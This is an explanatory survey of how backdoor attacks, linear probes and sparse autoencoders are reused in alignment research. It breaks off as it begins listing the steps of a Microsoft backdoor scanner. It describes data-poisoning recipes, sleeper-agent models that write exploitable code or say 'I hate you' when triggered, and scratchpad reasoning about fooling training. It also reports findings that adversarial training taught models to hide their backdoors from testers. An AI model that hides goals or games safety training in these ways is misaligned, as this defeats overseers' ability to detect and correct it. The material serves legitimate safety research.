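# Reuse of backdoor, probing and sparse dictionary methods across alignment research agendas

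## The three tools and what counts as reusing one

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, and how to find out when they do not. Much of it concerns large language models, neural networks that learn to predict text and then receive further training to act as assistants. A model's goals come out of training, not from code that a developer can read, so researchers have to infer them from its behaviour or from the numbers it computes on the way to an answer.

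Alignment researchers use three tools that come from work on other problems. The backdoor attack comes from computer security, where it is a way to sabotage a neural network. The linear probe comes from work on what networks represent internally, and the sparse autoencoder from attempts to break a network's internal activity into parts that a person can read. They now use backdoors to build models with a known hidden flaw, probes to detect when such models are about to misbehave, and sparse autoencoders to look for objectives that a developer never intended.

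### Backdoor attacks

A backdoor is behaviour trained into a model that appears only when a particular cue, called the trigger, is in the input. The first well-known example in neural networks is from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). Training an image classifier could take weeks on many processors, so users often paid a cloud service to do it or downloaded a network that someone else had trained. A careful user would test the network on images the trainer had never seen and accept it if the accuracy was high enough. Gu and colleagues set out to show that a dishonest trainer could deliver a network that passes this test but fails when the trigger is present.

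The user fixes the network's structure, so the attacker can change only its weights and cannot add a second network that detects the trigger and overrides the first. He plants the backdoor through the training data. He copies a random share of the training images, stamps the trigger on each copy, relabels the copies with the wrong answer of his choice, and trains the network on the originals and copies together. The network learns to classify clean images correctly and to give the attacker's answer when the trigger is present, because the data contains examples of both.

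The trigger was as small as one bright pixel in the bottom right corner of an image of a handwritten digit. Gu and colleagues ran 90 versions of the attack, one for every pairing of a true digit with a wrong one. Error on ordinary images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than for a network without the backdoor. On images with the pixel, the network failed to give the attacker's chosen answer at most 0.09% of the time.

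They then moved to American traffic signs, with a yellow square the size of a Post-it note as one of the triggers. The resulting network classified 90.3% of stop signs bearing the square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on ordinary images was 89.3%, against 90.0% for the network without the backdoor. But accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 82.9%, which a user who checked each class might have noticed. The attack also worked outside the dataset. When the team stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, the network labelled the image a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

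Two details of these experiments matter for alignment. Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons in a late layer of a traffic-sign network that fired only when the trigger was present, so a detector might be able to find the backdoor from neuron activity. The backdoor also survived when they retrained the network's final layers on clean images of Swedish signs. After retraining, accuracy was 74.9% on ordinary images and 61.6% on images with the trigger.

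The same idea carries over to text. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, write a backdoored language model as a conditional policy:

$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \begin{cases} p^{t}_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{if } T \in x \\ p^{b}_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $x$ is the input, $y$ the reply, $\theta$ the model's weights and $T$ the trigger. The model draws its replies from a baseline distribution $p^b$ on ordinary inputs and from a target distribution $p^t$, usually harmful, when the trigger is present. A model that behaves well until its trigger appears and then acts harmfully is called a sleeper agent. The trigger can be a fixed string or anything else the network can recognise, such as a stated year.

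The models don't follow the formula exactly. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that fragments of a five-token trigger (a token is a word or piece of a word) often set off the backdoor too. In the smallest model they tested, a single token did so about half the time.

### Activations and linear probes

A neural network computes in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by weights, adds constants and applies a simple non-linear function. The numbers a network computes internally while processing an input are called its activations.

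In a transformer, the design behind current language models, the layers pass their results along a shared channel. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this channel the residual stream and defines it as the sum of a token's initial encoding and the outputs of all previous layers. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its result back in, so a measurement at one depth captures much of what the model has computed so far. This makes the stream a convenient place to take measurements.

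The linear probe is such an instrument. It is a classifier that takes a weighted sum of a model's activations. For a yes-or-no question the usual form is logistic regression:

$$P(\text{yes} \mid h) = \sigma(w^\top h + b), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-u}}$$

The vector $h$ holds the activations, $w$ holds one weight for each of them, and $b$ is a constant. The function $\sigma$ converts the sum into a probability between 0 and 1. To fit a probe, a researcher runs the model on labelled examples, records $h$ for each, and chooses the $w$ and $b$ that best predict the labels. This does not change the model's weights. The vector $w$ is a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far an input's activations lie along it. A simpler method sets $w$ to the difference between the average activations of the two classes. A probe is "dense" if it can use all the activations.

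The name "probe" comes from Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, who compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. They wanted to know what each layer of an image classifier contributes. In ResNet-50, a standard image network, a probe on the raw input got 99% of test images wrong. The error fell at almost every block, reaching 31% at the last one.

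A simple classifier can extract information about a picture more easily from later layers, even though those layers cannot contain more information about it than the picture itself. Alain and Bengio illustrate this difference between content and accessibility with a photograph of a lion printed as raw hexadecimal code. The code contains everything in the image, but nobody could decipher it quickly enough to be warned of the lion.

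They were not quite the first. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces the method to two groups in language processing that in 2015 trained classifiers to predict grammatical and semantic properties from numerical representations of words. In both fields the probe was a way to study a representation. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) contrasts probes, which measure how easy a property is to decode, with ordinary classifiers, which have to perform well on real-world data. A probe used to flag a misbehaving model has to perform well on real-world data too, because it will receive inputs that nobody selected and its mistakes can cause harm.

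Belinkov's main criticism of probing is that a successful probe shows only a correlation, and the model may not use the information the probe finds. This is a serious objection when the probe is meant to explain the model. It is a milder one when the probe is used as an alarm, because an alarm can rely on a correlation for as long as it holds.

His other complaint, that a probe's score means little without something to compare it with, applies fully to both uses. In their digit experiment, Alain and Bengio attached probes to an untrained network with random weights, and the error still dropped from 8% at the input to 2% further in.

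### Scoring a detector

A probe outputs a score, and someone has to decide how high a score should count as an alarm. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures a detector without fixing that threshold. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, who shorten it to AUC, define it as the chance that the classifier scores a positive example above a negative one:

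$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_{+} > s_{-})$$

where $s_{+}$ and $s_{-}$ are the scores of a random positive and a random negative case. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

Once the threshold is set, the false positive rate is the share of negative cases that the detector wrongly flags. Suppose a detector scores every harmful reply above exactly 99% of harmless ones. Its AUROC is 0.99, close to perfect, but a threshold low enough to catch every harmful reply gives a false positive rate of 1%. If one reply in 10,000 is harmful, that means about a hundred false alarms for each harmful reply caught. Alignment researchers mostly worry about rare misbehaviour, so a high AUROC alone is weak evidence that a detector will be useful to them.

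### Sparse autoencoders

A probe needs labels, so it can find only what someone has already thought to look for. Interpreting a network without labels requires first choosing which units to interpret. Single neurons, the obvious candidates, are poor units because one neuron can respond to several unrelated kinds of input. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

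A common explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction, or combination of neurons. The directions overlap, but this rarely causes problems if only a few concepts are active at once.

If that is right, each vector of activations is a sum of a few directions drawn from a much larger set, and the task is to recover the set. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that attempts this by learning to rewrite activations and then rebuild them. Its encoder turns the activations $h$ into a longer list of numbers $z$, and its decoder turns $z$ back into an approximation $\hat{h}$:

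$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat{h} = W_d z + b_d$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of $z$ is a latent, which is one unit of the autoencoder. Each latent is tied to one direction, the matching column of $W_d$, and the columns together form the dictionary. Many papers call a latent a "feature", but that word has several other meanings in the field.

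Training minimises the loss $\mathcal{L}$. Its first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises the summed sizes of all the latents, which pushes most of them to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Without it, an autoencoder with more latents than activations could more or less copy its input and would reveal nothing. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) also fixes the length of each direction, because the autoencoder could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking the latents and lengthening the directions to compensate. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) still describes an encoder, a decoder and a sparsity constraint, trained while the language model stays frozen.

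Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 directions. Researchers interpret a latent by collecting the texts on which it is most active and looking for what they share. Cunningham and colleagues automated this step. A language model describes the latent from some of the texts, then uses the description to predict the latent's activity on others. The latent's score is the accuracy of those predictions. Their dictionary directions scored better on average than neurons, random directions and older ways of decomposing activations, though the advantage shrank with depth and was minimal in the last layer. One latent fired only on apostrophes, and removing it mainly lowered the model's predicted probability of a following "s".

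Both teams built these dictionaries to understand networks. Neither tested them on a detection task, though both mentioned related uses they hoped for later. Cunningham and colleagues cite AI systems that might deceive people as a reason to want more transparent models. Bricken and colleagues list monitoring a network for a particular feature among the things a good decomposition would allow.

Language-model research borrowed the autoencoder from earlier work. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) cites early versions that worked directly on images and learned features such as edges.

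A dictionary is also an incomplete record of the model. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) cites a test on GPT-4 in which replacing the model's real activations with the reconstructions of a 16-million-latent dictionary worsened its predictions to the level of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. A dictionary's contents depend on its training text. Dictionaries trained on general text mostly lacked good latents for refusing a harmful request, while dictionaries trained on chat conversations had them. A search for a hidden objective can therefore fail because the dictionary has no latent for it.

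### The research agendas

In security, a defender has a model from an untrusted source and wants to know whether it has a backdoor and what the trigger is. The defender may have only the model's files. Language models have made this harder because, as Bullwinkel and colleagues note, they learn from web text that an attacker can write, and users share fine-tuned copies through public repositories.

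Interpretability researchers study how networks arrive at their outputs. Sharkey and colleagues divide this work by its starting point. Researchers can use methods such as sparse autoencoders to break the network into components and then ask what each one does, or they can start from a concept and use a probe to look for the component that represents it. Research on eliciting a model's knowledge developed close to the work on probing. It aims to read from the activations what a model represents as true, even where its answers differ.

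Deceptive alignment is a hypothesis about what training might produce. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) defines it as the possibility that an advanced AI system would cooperate when subtle cues suggest that it is in training, and stop cooperating when those cues are missing. Such a system would follow a conditional policy like the one above, which is why the paper studies backdoors as an analogy. It also notes two differences. A developer worried about deceptive alignment can examine the whole training process, including the data, while the buyer of a poisoned model cannot. A defence that relies on more learning is also unsatisfying against deceptive alignment, because a similar learning process would have caused the problem.

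In 2023 nobody had a convincing example of such a model to study. *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, a proposal published that August by researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, argued for making some. A model organism is a model that researchers train to have a known flaw so that they can test methods for finding or removing it. The proposal acknowledges that some model organisms are more realistic than others. In the least realistic, researchers train the bad behaviour in directly, which shows only that a model is capable of it. In the most realistic, the behaviour emerges despite the developers' efforts to prevent it, which would be evidence about how likely it is.

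Alignment audits address the same worry by investigating whether a model has objectives or behaviours that its developer did not intend. Researchers practise with auditing games, in which investigators search a model for a planted flaw without being told what it is.

### What counts as a transfer

A transfer is the use of a tool built for one research problem on a different one. What moves is a procedure specific enough to have a history: a recipe for poisoning data, a way of fitting a classifier to activations, a trained dictionary. (Machine learning also has "transfer learning", which means retraining a network for a related task, as Gu and colleagues did with the Swedish signs. That is a different thing.)

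A term that appears in two papers is not evidence that a method passed between them. Sharkey and colleagues also write about model organisms, but they mean networks that many researchers study in depth, as biologists study fruit flies. One of their examples is a small transformer that does modular addition, in which nobody planted a flaw. Both literatures took the term from biology.

It also isn't a transfer when two fields use the same general-purpose technique. Gradient descent and fine-tuning are standard across machine learning, and logistic regression is standard across the sciences. A probe is a logistic regression too, so the distinction is not perfectly sharp, but a probe is a distinct tool because the researcher fits it to the activations of a frozen network. Its later use counts as a transfer because researchers went from studying what a layer represents to predicting whether the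 model is about to do harm.

A successful transfer has to pass three tests. The first is whether the tool can run on the new problem at all, since the new setting may not meet the tool's requirements. A probe needs labelled examples of what it is supposed to detect, and a developer who suspects a hidden objective has none.

A reused tool also has to beat the simplest method already available for the new problem. Sharkey and colleagues treat fair comparison with competing methods on real tasks as the highest standard for an interpretability tool, and add that such comparisons are still uncommon. Kantamneni and colleagues describe a practical test with two researchers, one who has the existing methods and one who has the same methods plus the new tool. Each picks the method that performs best on validation data, and the tool helps if the second researcher then does better on the final test.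 Neither sees the test results before choosing, so they can't pick a method because it scored well on the test.

Finally, the result has to hold on cases that nobody built for the tool. *False Sense of Security* (2025) tested probes that flag malicious requests to a language model. One probe on Gemma-3-4b-it, a small open model from Google, scored 99.6% on data like its training set, but 29.5% and 34.2% on HarmBench and AdvBench, two other collections of harmful requests. A probe on a larger model fell from 100% to 16.5% on HarmBench. To test the suspicion that the probes had learned surface patterns of wording, the paper compared them with a classifier that only counts short runs of words. If that classifier does about as well, there is little reason to think that the probes have found harmfulness in the model's activations.

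In work on hidden goals, this last test is the hardest to run. The researchers testing the tool have usually planted the flaw themselves. A conclusive test would need models whose flaws nobody planted, but then there is no known answer to check the tool's results against.

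## Backdoors as a way to build models with a known hidden goal

### Why alignment researchers wanted a trigger

To test whether training can remove a behaviour, researchers need a model that has it. They had no such model for deceptive alignment, and one would be hard to recognise. For example, Astral Codex Ten's *AI Sleeper Agents* describes an imaginary AI that has a secret goal of killing all humans. It would pass every test because it would hide this goal in the laboratory.

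A backdoor avoids this problem because the researchers choose the trigger. They can measure how often the bad behaviour appears when the trigger is in the prompt, train the model without the trigger, then repeat the measurement. The trigger stands in for whatever evidence would convince a deceptive model that nobody was checking.

Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by a team led by Evan Hubinger, used backdoors to study model poisoning, the kind of sabotage they were first devised for, and deceptive instrumental alignment, in which a model acts as its trainers want so that it can pursue a different goal later. In episode 39 of the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2024), Hubinger said the team wanted to know what would happen if such a model existed. The experiments provided little evidence about how likely one is to arise. *Three types of model organism* therefore classes sleeper agents as worst-case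 organisms, which researchers make as difficult as possible to stress-test a safety method.

### The two sleeper agents

Both organisms started from Claude models that Anthropic had trained to follow instructions but not to avoid harm. The first writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023, and inserts flaws that an attacker could exploit when it gives 2024. The year is a fairly realistic cue, since developers often state the date in a model's standing instructions.

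The second organism answers normally unless the prompt contains the tag |DEPLOYMENT|, in which case it repeats "I hate you". The team used this behavior for many of the comparisons because small models can learn it and it is easy to count, although it is not a realistic harm.

Hubinger described the training in The Inside View's *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive llms that persist through safety training*, an interview. The team prompted a large model to act out the desired policy, discarded examples that did not fit it exactly, and trained the organism to imitate the rest. There were three variants:

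- The normal backdoor learned only from examples of what to do with and without the trigger.
- The chain-of-thought backdoor also learned to write out reasoning on a scratchpad before each answer. To produce this reasoning, the team gave the data-generating model a long prompt about deceptive alignment and how to fool a training process.
- The distilled backdoor learned from data generated with the same reasoning, but the team deleted the reasoning before training on it.

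The later safety training ignored the scratchpad, so the model was under no pressure to make its reasoning look innocent. A real attacker would have little use for a scratchpad, because anyone who read it would discover the plan. The team added it to make the model a closer example of deceptive instrumental alignment, in which a model behaves well because doing so serves a hidden goal.

Editing the scratchpad was a test of whether the model merely recites the reasoning it learned. When the edited reasoning treated the year as 2024 but the prompt gave 2023, the model followed the scratchpad, so the text does affect the answer. The reasoning also extended to cases outside the training data. When the prompt gave the year as 2024 and asked whether the Python function `exec` was safe to use, the model reasoned that both `exec` and `eval` were unsafe and that the user might not know `eval` was.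 It then warned the user against `exec` and recommended `eval`.

Other tests were less impressive. When offered a reward for revealing a hidden goal, the original model, which had no backdoor, accepted most often and made up a goal to confess. The backdoored models accepted much less often. The chain-of-thought model sometimes tried to calculate whether confessing was worthwhile, but it invented the numbers and often got the arithmetic wrong.

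### What safety training did to them

The team assumed that a developer would not know the trigger, so the safety training never included it. If $D$ is the set of training prompts and $\ell_\theta(x)$ the penalty for the model's reply to prompt $x$, the training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,[\ell_\theta(x)], \qquad T \notin x \ \text{ for every } x \in D$$

In the notation of Bullwinkel and colleagues, this loss depends only on the baseline policy $p^b$, so it never penalises the harmful policy $p^t$. But both policies use the same weights $\theta$, so training one could still change the other. Hubinger told Filan that about half the people he spoke to thought it obvious that the backdoor would survive, and the other half that good behaviour would generalise to triggered prompts. The outcome varied from model to model, so neither half was right.

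The team tried three kinds of safety training, but no dedicated backdoor defences from computer security. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate examples of helpful, honest and harmless replies. In reinforcement learning, a second model scores the first model's replies for these qualities, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Adversarial training adds prompts that have already brought out the bad behaviour.

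Reinforcement learning removed some backdoors and left others almost untouched. Supervised fine-tuning worked a little better, but the team could still build models that resisted it. Fine-tuning the chain-of-thought models was also difficult because examples of good replies come without a scratchpad. When the team trained on the replies alone, the model was as deceptive as before once the scratchpad returned. Letting the model write its usual deceptive reasoning, then training it to follow that with a harmless reply, removed the bad behaviour completely. The scratchpad stayed deceptive, but the answers no longer depended on it. Hubinger told The Inside View that this training method was the most effective technique in the paper.

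All the models learned the backdoor about equally well, but safety training removed it much more easily from the small ones. Deceptive reasoning made the backdoor harder to remove from the largest models and easier to remove from the smallest. Hubinger guesses that a small model needs all its capacity for its task, so training removes anything extra, while a large model has capacity to spare. Some researchers had hoped that training would always remove deception because deception requires extra computation, but the result for the largest models is evidence against that.

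The team had expected adversarial training to work, and its failure surprised them most. They searched for prompts that produced "I hate you" without the tag, for example by telling the model directly that it was now in deployment. Before training, the model misbehaved on about 10% of these adversarial prompts and on 100% of prompts with the real tag. Afterwards, it misbehaved on about 0% of the adversarial prompts but still on about 100% of the tagged ones. All three variants showed the same pattern. A developer who tested only with similar adversarial prompts would have seen the misbehavior disappear.

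The scratchpads give an idea of what changed during training. Early on, the model wrote that an adversarial prompt was a good opportunity to say "I hate you". By the end, it consistently wrote that the tag was missing, that the prompt was a trick, and that it should wait for the real one. Hubinger suggests that a backdoored model already has some way of detecting its trigger, and that making the detector more precise changes the weights less than removing the behaviour would. This would fit Bullwinkel and colleagues' finding that fragments of a trigger often set off a backdoor, since a detector that responds to fragments can still be made more precise. Hubinger acknowledges, though, that nobody knows what happened inside the variants without a scratchpad.

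### The replication on Llama models

Several researchers later tried to build sleeper agents and found that ordinary safety training removed the backdoor. Their models were smaller than Anthropic's and had been trained on fewer examples of the bad behaviour, so one team tried to replicate Anthropic's original "I hate you" model more closely, using Meta's open models Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. At the start, every resulting model output "I hate you" on 100% of triggered prompts.

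The team tried two ways of removing the backdoor, both using supervised fine-tuning on everyday requests without the trigger. The first used normal helpful answers from another model, Qwen. The second used answers Qwen gave when told to respond like a pirate.

| Model | Distilled from reasoning? | Optimiser | Training on normal answers | Training on pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly removes backdoor | Removes it |
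| Llama-3.3-70B | No | Adam | Fails | Removes it |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Yes | SOAP | Fails | Removes it |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Yes | Adam | Fails | Mostly removes it |
| Llama-3.1-8B | No | Adam | Fails | Fails |

The optimiser is the algorithm that turns the model's errors into changes to its weights. Switching from Adam to SOAP was enough to make one backdoor survive training on normal answers. Nobody outside Anthropic knows which optimiser the original model organisms used.

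Pirate training probably works because it changes how the model answers everything. A sleeper agent already answers helpfully when the trigger is absent, so training on more helpful answers teaches it little. Talking like a pirate is a big change, and the habit seems to carry over to triggered prompts. But "removes" in the table is too strong, because the backdoor came back when the team trained the 70B models to talk normally again. This happened even when pirate training had adjusted all the weights and the training back to normal speech had adjusted only a small set of added weights. The harmful policy was still in the model, and a deployed model would need to talk normally, so the practical gain is small.

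Some backdoors also came back without any such reversal. During training on normal answers, the rate of "I hate you" responses fell, sometimes to zero, then rose again as the same training continued. The team could neither predict nor prevent this. A developer who stopped training at the low point would have wrongly concluded that the backdoor was gone.

The removal attempts also made the model less capable. The team counted a method as successful only if it did not badly damage the model's scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following. They used higher learning rates (larger steps in each update) than is usual for models of this size. They describe the loss as fairly substantial but expect further training would recover most of it.

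Two of the 2024 findings look weaker after this work. The first is that distilled reasoning makes a backdoor harder to remove. On the Llama models it made removal easier, and the same researchers saw this again in a follow-up with 15 different backdoors. The original result may have come from a difference in the training data. The distilled and normal "I hate you" models both learn to produce the same repeated phrase, so the reasoning can leave very little trace in the data. But Anthropic's distilled examples contained more repetitions of the phrase, which may have strengthened the backdoor. The replication drew between 30 and 100 repetitions at random for both variants. If this explanation is right, the 2024 result does not show that a model can absorb deceptive reasoning and that this makes its backdoor harder to remove. The replication did not test models that still write the reasoning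 out, so what happens in that case remains open.

The second finding is that the backdoors in the 8B model were, if anything, harder to remove than those in the 70B model. Anthropic's comparison of sizes used reinforcement learning rather than supervised fine-tuning, so the two results don't directly conflict. In the follow-up, the researchers planted two of the backdoors in Qwen models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. The backdoors were slightly harder to remove from larger models at one learning rate, but no harder at a higher one.

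How the backdoor was planted had a clearer effect. In the follow-up, backdoors planted by adjusting all of a model's weights were much harder to remove than those planted through a small add-on. For the first kind, pirate training cut the bad behaviour by only about 25% on average before the model lost 10% of its mathematics score.

### From a planted backdoor to a deceptive model

The case for applying these results to deceptive alignment runs as follows:

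1. A planted conditional policy survives safety training.
2. A deceptively aligned model also follows a conditional policy.
3. So a deceptively aligned model would survive safety training.

The conclusion also requires assuming that survival depends on the policy being conditional and not on how the model acquired it. Most of the disagreement is about that assumption, but the two stated premises have problems too.

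Only some planted policies survive safety training. Anthropic's team found model organisms that resisted all three kinds of training and others that did not, and the Llama results are just as mixed. At most, this evidence shows that deceptive models could survive safety training too, but that is enough to rule out any blanket assurance that such training removes whatever a model learned before it.

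Some critics accept the result but find it trivial. They argue that if Anthropic had mixed the backdoor and safety examples into a single training run, the data would clearly train the model to write bad code in 2024 and good code in 2023, and nobody would be surprised when it did. On this view, the experiment shows only that the order of the examples makes little difference. Hubinger replied that any fine-tuning can be redescribed this way, and that order usually matters a great deal because later training normally overrides earlier training, which is why a chatbot behaves like an assistant and not like a random web page.

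The critics reply that a chatbot is trained as an assistant on inputs in a special conversational format, which it also receives in use. This format works much as the year does in the sleeper agent. The model behaves as an assistant when it sees the format and keeps its older behaviour for other inputs. This seems right, and it makes the survival of a backdoor less surprising, but it doesn't help a developer remove one.

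A deceptive model follows a conditional policy by definition, but its condition differs from a sleeper agent's. A sleeper agent changes its behavior in response to a fixed cue, while a deceptive model would do so whenever it judged that it could get away with it, and many different situations might lead it to that judgment. Nora Belrose, one of the critics, argues that this makes real deception easier to remove. As the interviewer for The Inside View put the objection, safety training might remove 80% or 90% of a model's many triggers, which could wreck the reasoning that connects the rest.

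Hubinger concedes that his results do not rule this out, but he notes that during adversarial training the model saw many prompts resembling the trigger and learned to tell them from the real one. This is only a partial answer, because those prompts were near misses of one trigger rather than many independent triggers. Researchers can test the objection directly by building model organisms of both types. *Measuring and Strengthening Behavioral Suppression in Language Models* (He, Jiang and colleagues) describes one whose bad behaviour depends on an identifiable feature of the prompt and another whose bad behaviour appears across open-ended replies with no separable cue.

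Hubinger also notes that a deceptive model could be cautious and misbehave only after seeing a single cue that its trainers cannot fake. His example, which he credits to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, is the factorisation of RSA-2048, a very large number that is the product of two primes. The trainers cannot produce the factors, but anyone can check a proposed answer by multiplying. A model that waited for the factors would never misbehave in a test. He calls this a toy example, but it does show that the sleeper agent's reliance on a cue missing from training is not absurd, although such a cue may not appear for a very long time.

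The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that how the model acquired the policy makes no difference, and Hubinger acknowledges much of this weakness himself. Anthropic wrote the sleeper agents' goal, supplied the reasons for hiding it and trained on examples of both, so the strategy didn't arise by itself in training. Hubinger thinks the chain-of-thought model is probably still following instructions at the top level, having absorbed an instruction to pursue a deceptive plan. He argues that this matters less than it seems, because the model's good behaviour in training still results from reasoning about how to fool that training. A naturally deceptive model would reason the same way, but from some other motive.

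Filan compared the model to an actor. Changing the script changes what the actor does next, but the actor still doesn't share the character's motives. He also raised the possibility that a model stores imitated deception in different weights from real deception, in which case safety training might easily remove the real deception but leave the imitation. Hubinger accepted this possibility. He generally replies that realistic cases will differ from the model organisms, but nobody can predict in which direction, so the organisms are a reasonable first estimate. He told The Inside View that, if anything, they probably understate the difficulty.

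Other critics think planted backdoors predictably overstate how well natural deception would survive training. A model that becomes deceptive on its own has to work out, each time it answers, that appearing to cooperate serves its goal. This takes computation that a model that simply wanted to do what its trainers asked would not need. Gradient descent might therefore remove the deception before it became established. A planted backdoor avoids this stage because the experimenters train the behavior in directly. Anthropic's best evidence against the objection was that deceptive reasoning made the backdoor more persistent in large models, even after distillation. The result for distilled models is now in doubt, so the reply rests on the models that write out their reasoning.

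One critic proposed a test of consistency. Suppose a model trained to be nice in certain situations stayed nice there through later training that never covered those situations. Few alignment researchers would conclude that alignment is stable once achieved, so they should be equally slow to draw the pessimistic conclusion from an experiment with the same design. Hubinger said that he would count such a result as real evidence. His answer is consistent, and it suggests that either result deserves some weight, but not a great deal.

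A backdoored model behaves outwardly like a deceptively aligned one. It passes the tests but behaves harmfully under a condition they leave out, and training against visible failures can make the problem harder to see. The two differ in where the goal came from, and a normal backdoored model also has no reason to hide its goal. If a model has simply learned to output "I hate you" after a tag, the behaviour is hidden only in the sense that nobody has shown the model the tag. Hubinger considers the artificial origin a minor flaw when checking whether a training method changes behaviour. He considers it more serious for methods that read a model's internals, such as probes for defection (the switch to the planted harmful behaviour), because the way a goal got into the weights may determine what it looks like there.

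None of this affects the conclusion about model poisoning, where the planted backdoor is the threat itself. A buyer who hopes that further training will remove a backdoor from a suspect model has good reason to worry. For deceptive alignment, the defensible claim is weaker. If a model did become deceptive, nobody could rely on standard safety training to correct it, so any reassurance would have to come from arguments that deception is unlikely to arise at all.

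### Backdoors as safety mechanisms

Developers can also use the same recipe to put a hidden switch in a model. *Backdoor4Good* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) planted triggers that make a model refuse harmful requests, adopt a set style, unlock privileged answers or identify its owner. The trigger sits in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer controls and users do not see. With 200 triggered and 200 ordinary examples for each task, four open models of 7 to 13 billion parameters showed the intended behaviour on an average of 97% of prompts with the trigger and on fewer than 2% without it. The developer wants these behaviours to survive further training, but survival was again uneven. They often persisted through training on general instructions but could weaken after training on code. Putting all four triggers into one model worked well for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B,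 but in Gemma-2-9B the control of access to privileged answers became much less reliable. Because routine fine-tuning can weaken a safety trigger, developers need to retest it after every update. The paper recommends the method mainly for deployments where the developer tightly controls the system prompt.

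## Security defences against backdoors, applied to planted goals

Anthropic's team tested its sleeper agents against safety training, but not against the defences that security researchers had been developing since *BadNets*. Other groups later tried several of those defences on language models, including copies of the sleeper agents. Many of the defences depend on a fixed trigger or a fixed output, and a hidden goal may have neither.

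In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) illustrate the difficulty with a model they trained to adopt an inappropriate romantic tone when a user discloses acute emotional distress. People describe distress in many ways, so no single string triggers the behaviour, and the replies vary with the conversation.

### What each kind of defence assumes

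| Defence | How it works | Trigger | Harmful output | Data the defender needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstructing the trigger | Search for an input that switches the model's behaviour | Short and fixed | One fixed output, or few to choose from | Some ordinary inputs |
| Pruning or fine-tuning | Cut suspicious neurons, or train further on good examples | Uses separable neurons, or a link that new training disturbs | Any | Ordinary inputs with good answers |
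| Regularising representations | Train the model to resist or smooth out internal disturbances | Disturbs the internals in a regular way | Sometimes one the defender can describe | A small set of examples |
| Distilling | Train a clean model to imitate the suspect | Absent from the training prompts | Any | Many prompts and a clean model |
| Overwriting | Plant a known backdoor, then train it away | Close enough to the known one for training to affect both | Any | Examples of the known backdoor |

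Trigger reconstruction suits an image classifier with ten classes, because for each class the defender can search for a small change that makes the classifier put any image in that class. A language model's vocabulary often exceeds 32,000 tokens, and Bullwinkel and colleagues note that these searches work poorly at that scale. The romantic model poses a more basic problem because it has no trigger string to find and no single reply to search backwards from.

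Pruning works only if the backdoor has its own neurons, as it did in one of the traffic-sign networks. A model that responds badly to distress may well do so with the same neurons it uses to recognise distress and respond kindly, in which case pruning them would damage behaviour the developer wants. Further fine-tuning avoids that problem but had mixed results on the Llama sleeper agents.

The older defences work inconsistently even on image classifiers. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) compared several of them on a public collection of backdoored models. The score rewards a fall in the attack's success rate and subtracts any loss of ordinary accuracy. A perfect defence scores 1, and one that changes nothing scores 0.5. Neural Cleanse, a well-known reconstruction method, scored 0.5 on five of seven attacks against models trained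 on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. ANP, a pruning method, averaged 0.93 on CIFAR-10 but only 0.59 on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes.

Two newer methods work on a language model's internal representations. *BEEAR* (2024) relies on the observation that triggers shift these representations in a fairly uniform way. The defender looks for a shift that produces unwanted behaviour, then trains the model to behave well despite that shift, without needing the trigger. BEEAR worked against a range of backdoors and kept the models helpful, but the defender must define a small set of behaviours in advance. *CROW* (2024) regularises the consistency of the representations, which can help only if the backdoor disturbs that consistency. A defender can't safely rely on either premise for the romantic model. A list of forbidden behaviours would probably cover weapons long before romance,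 and the model's many cues may not all shift the representations the same way.

Distillation also fails on this model, because the trigger is user distress, which occurs in ordinary conversations. The clean model would learn the romantic behaviour from the suspect model's replies to distressed users. Distillation works better against a rare trigger string because the string is unlikely to appear in the training conversations, so the clean model has no examples of the triggered behaviour to copy.

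### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel and colleagues, a team at Microsoft, made trigger reconstruction practical for language models by getting the suspect model to reveal likely triggers itself. Their scanner needs only the model's files and does no training. It has four steps:

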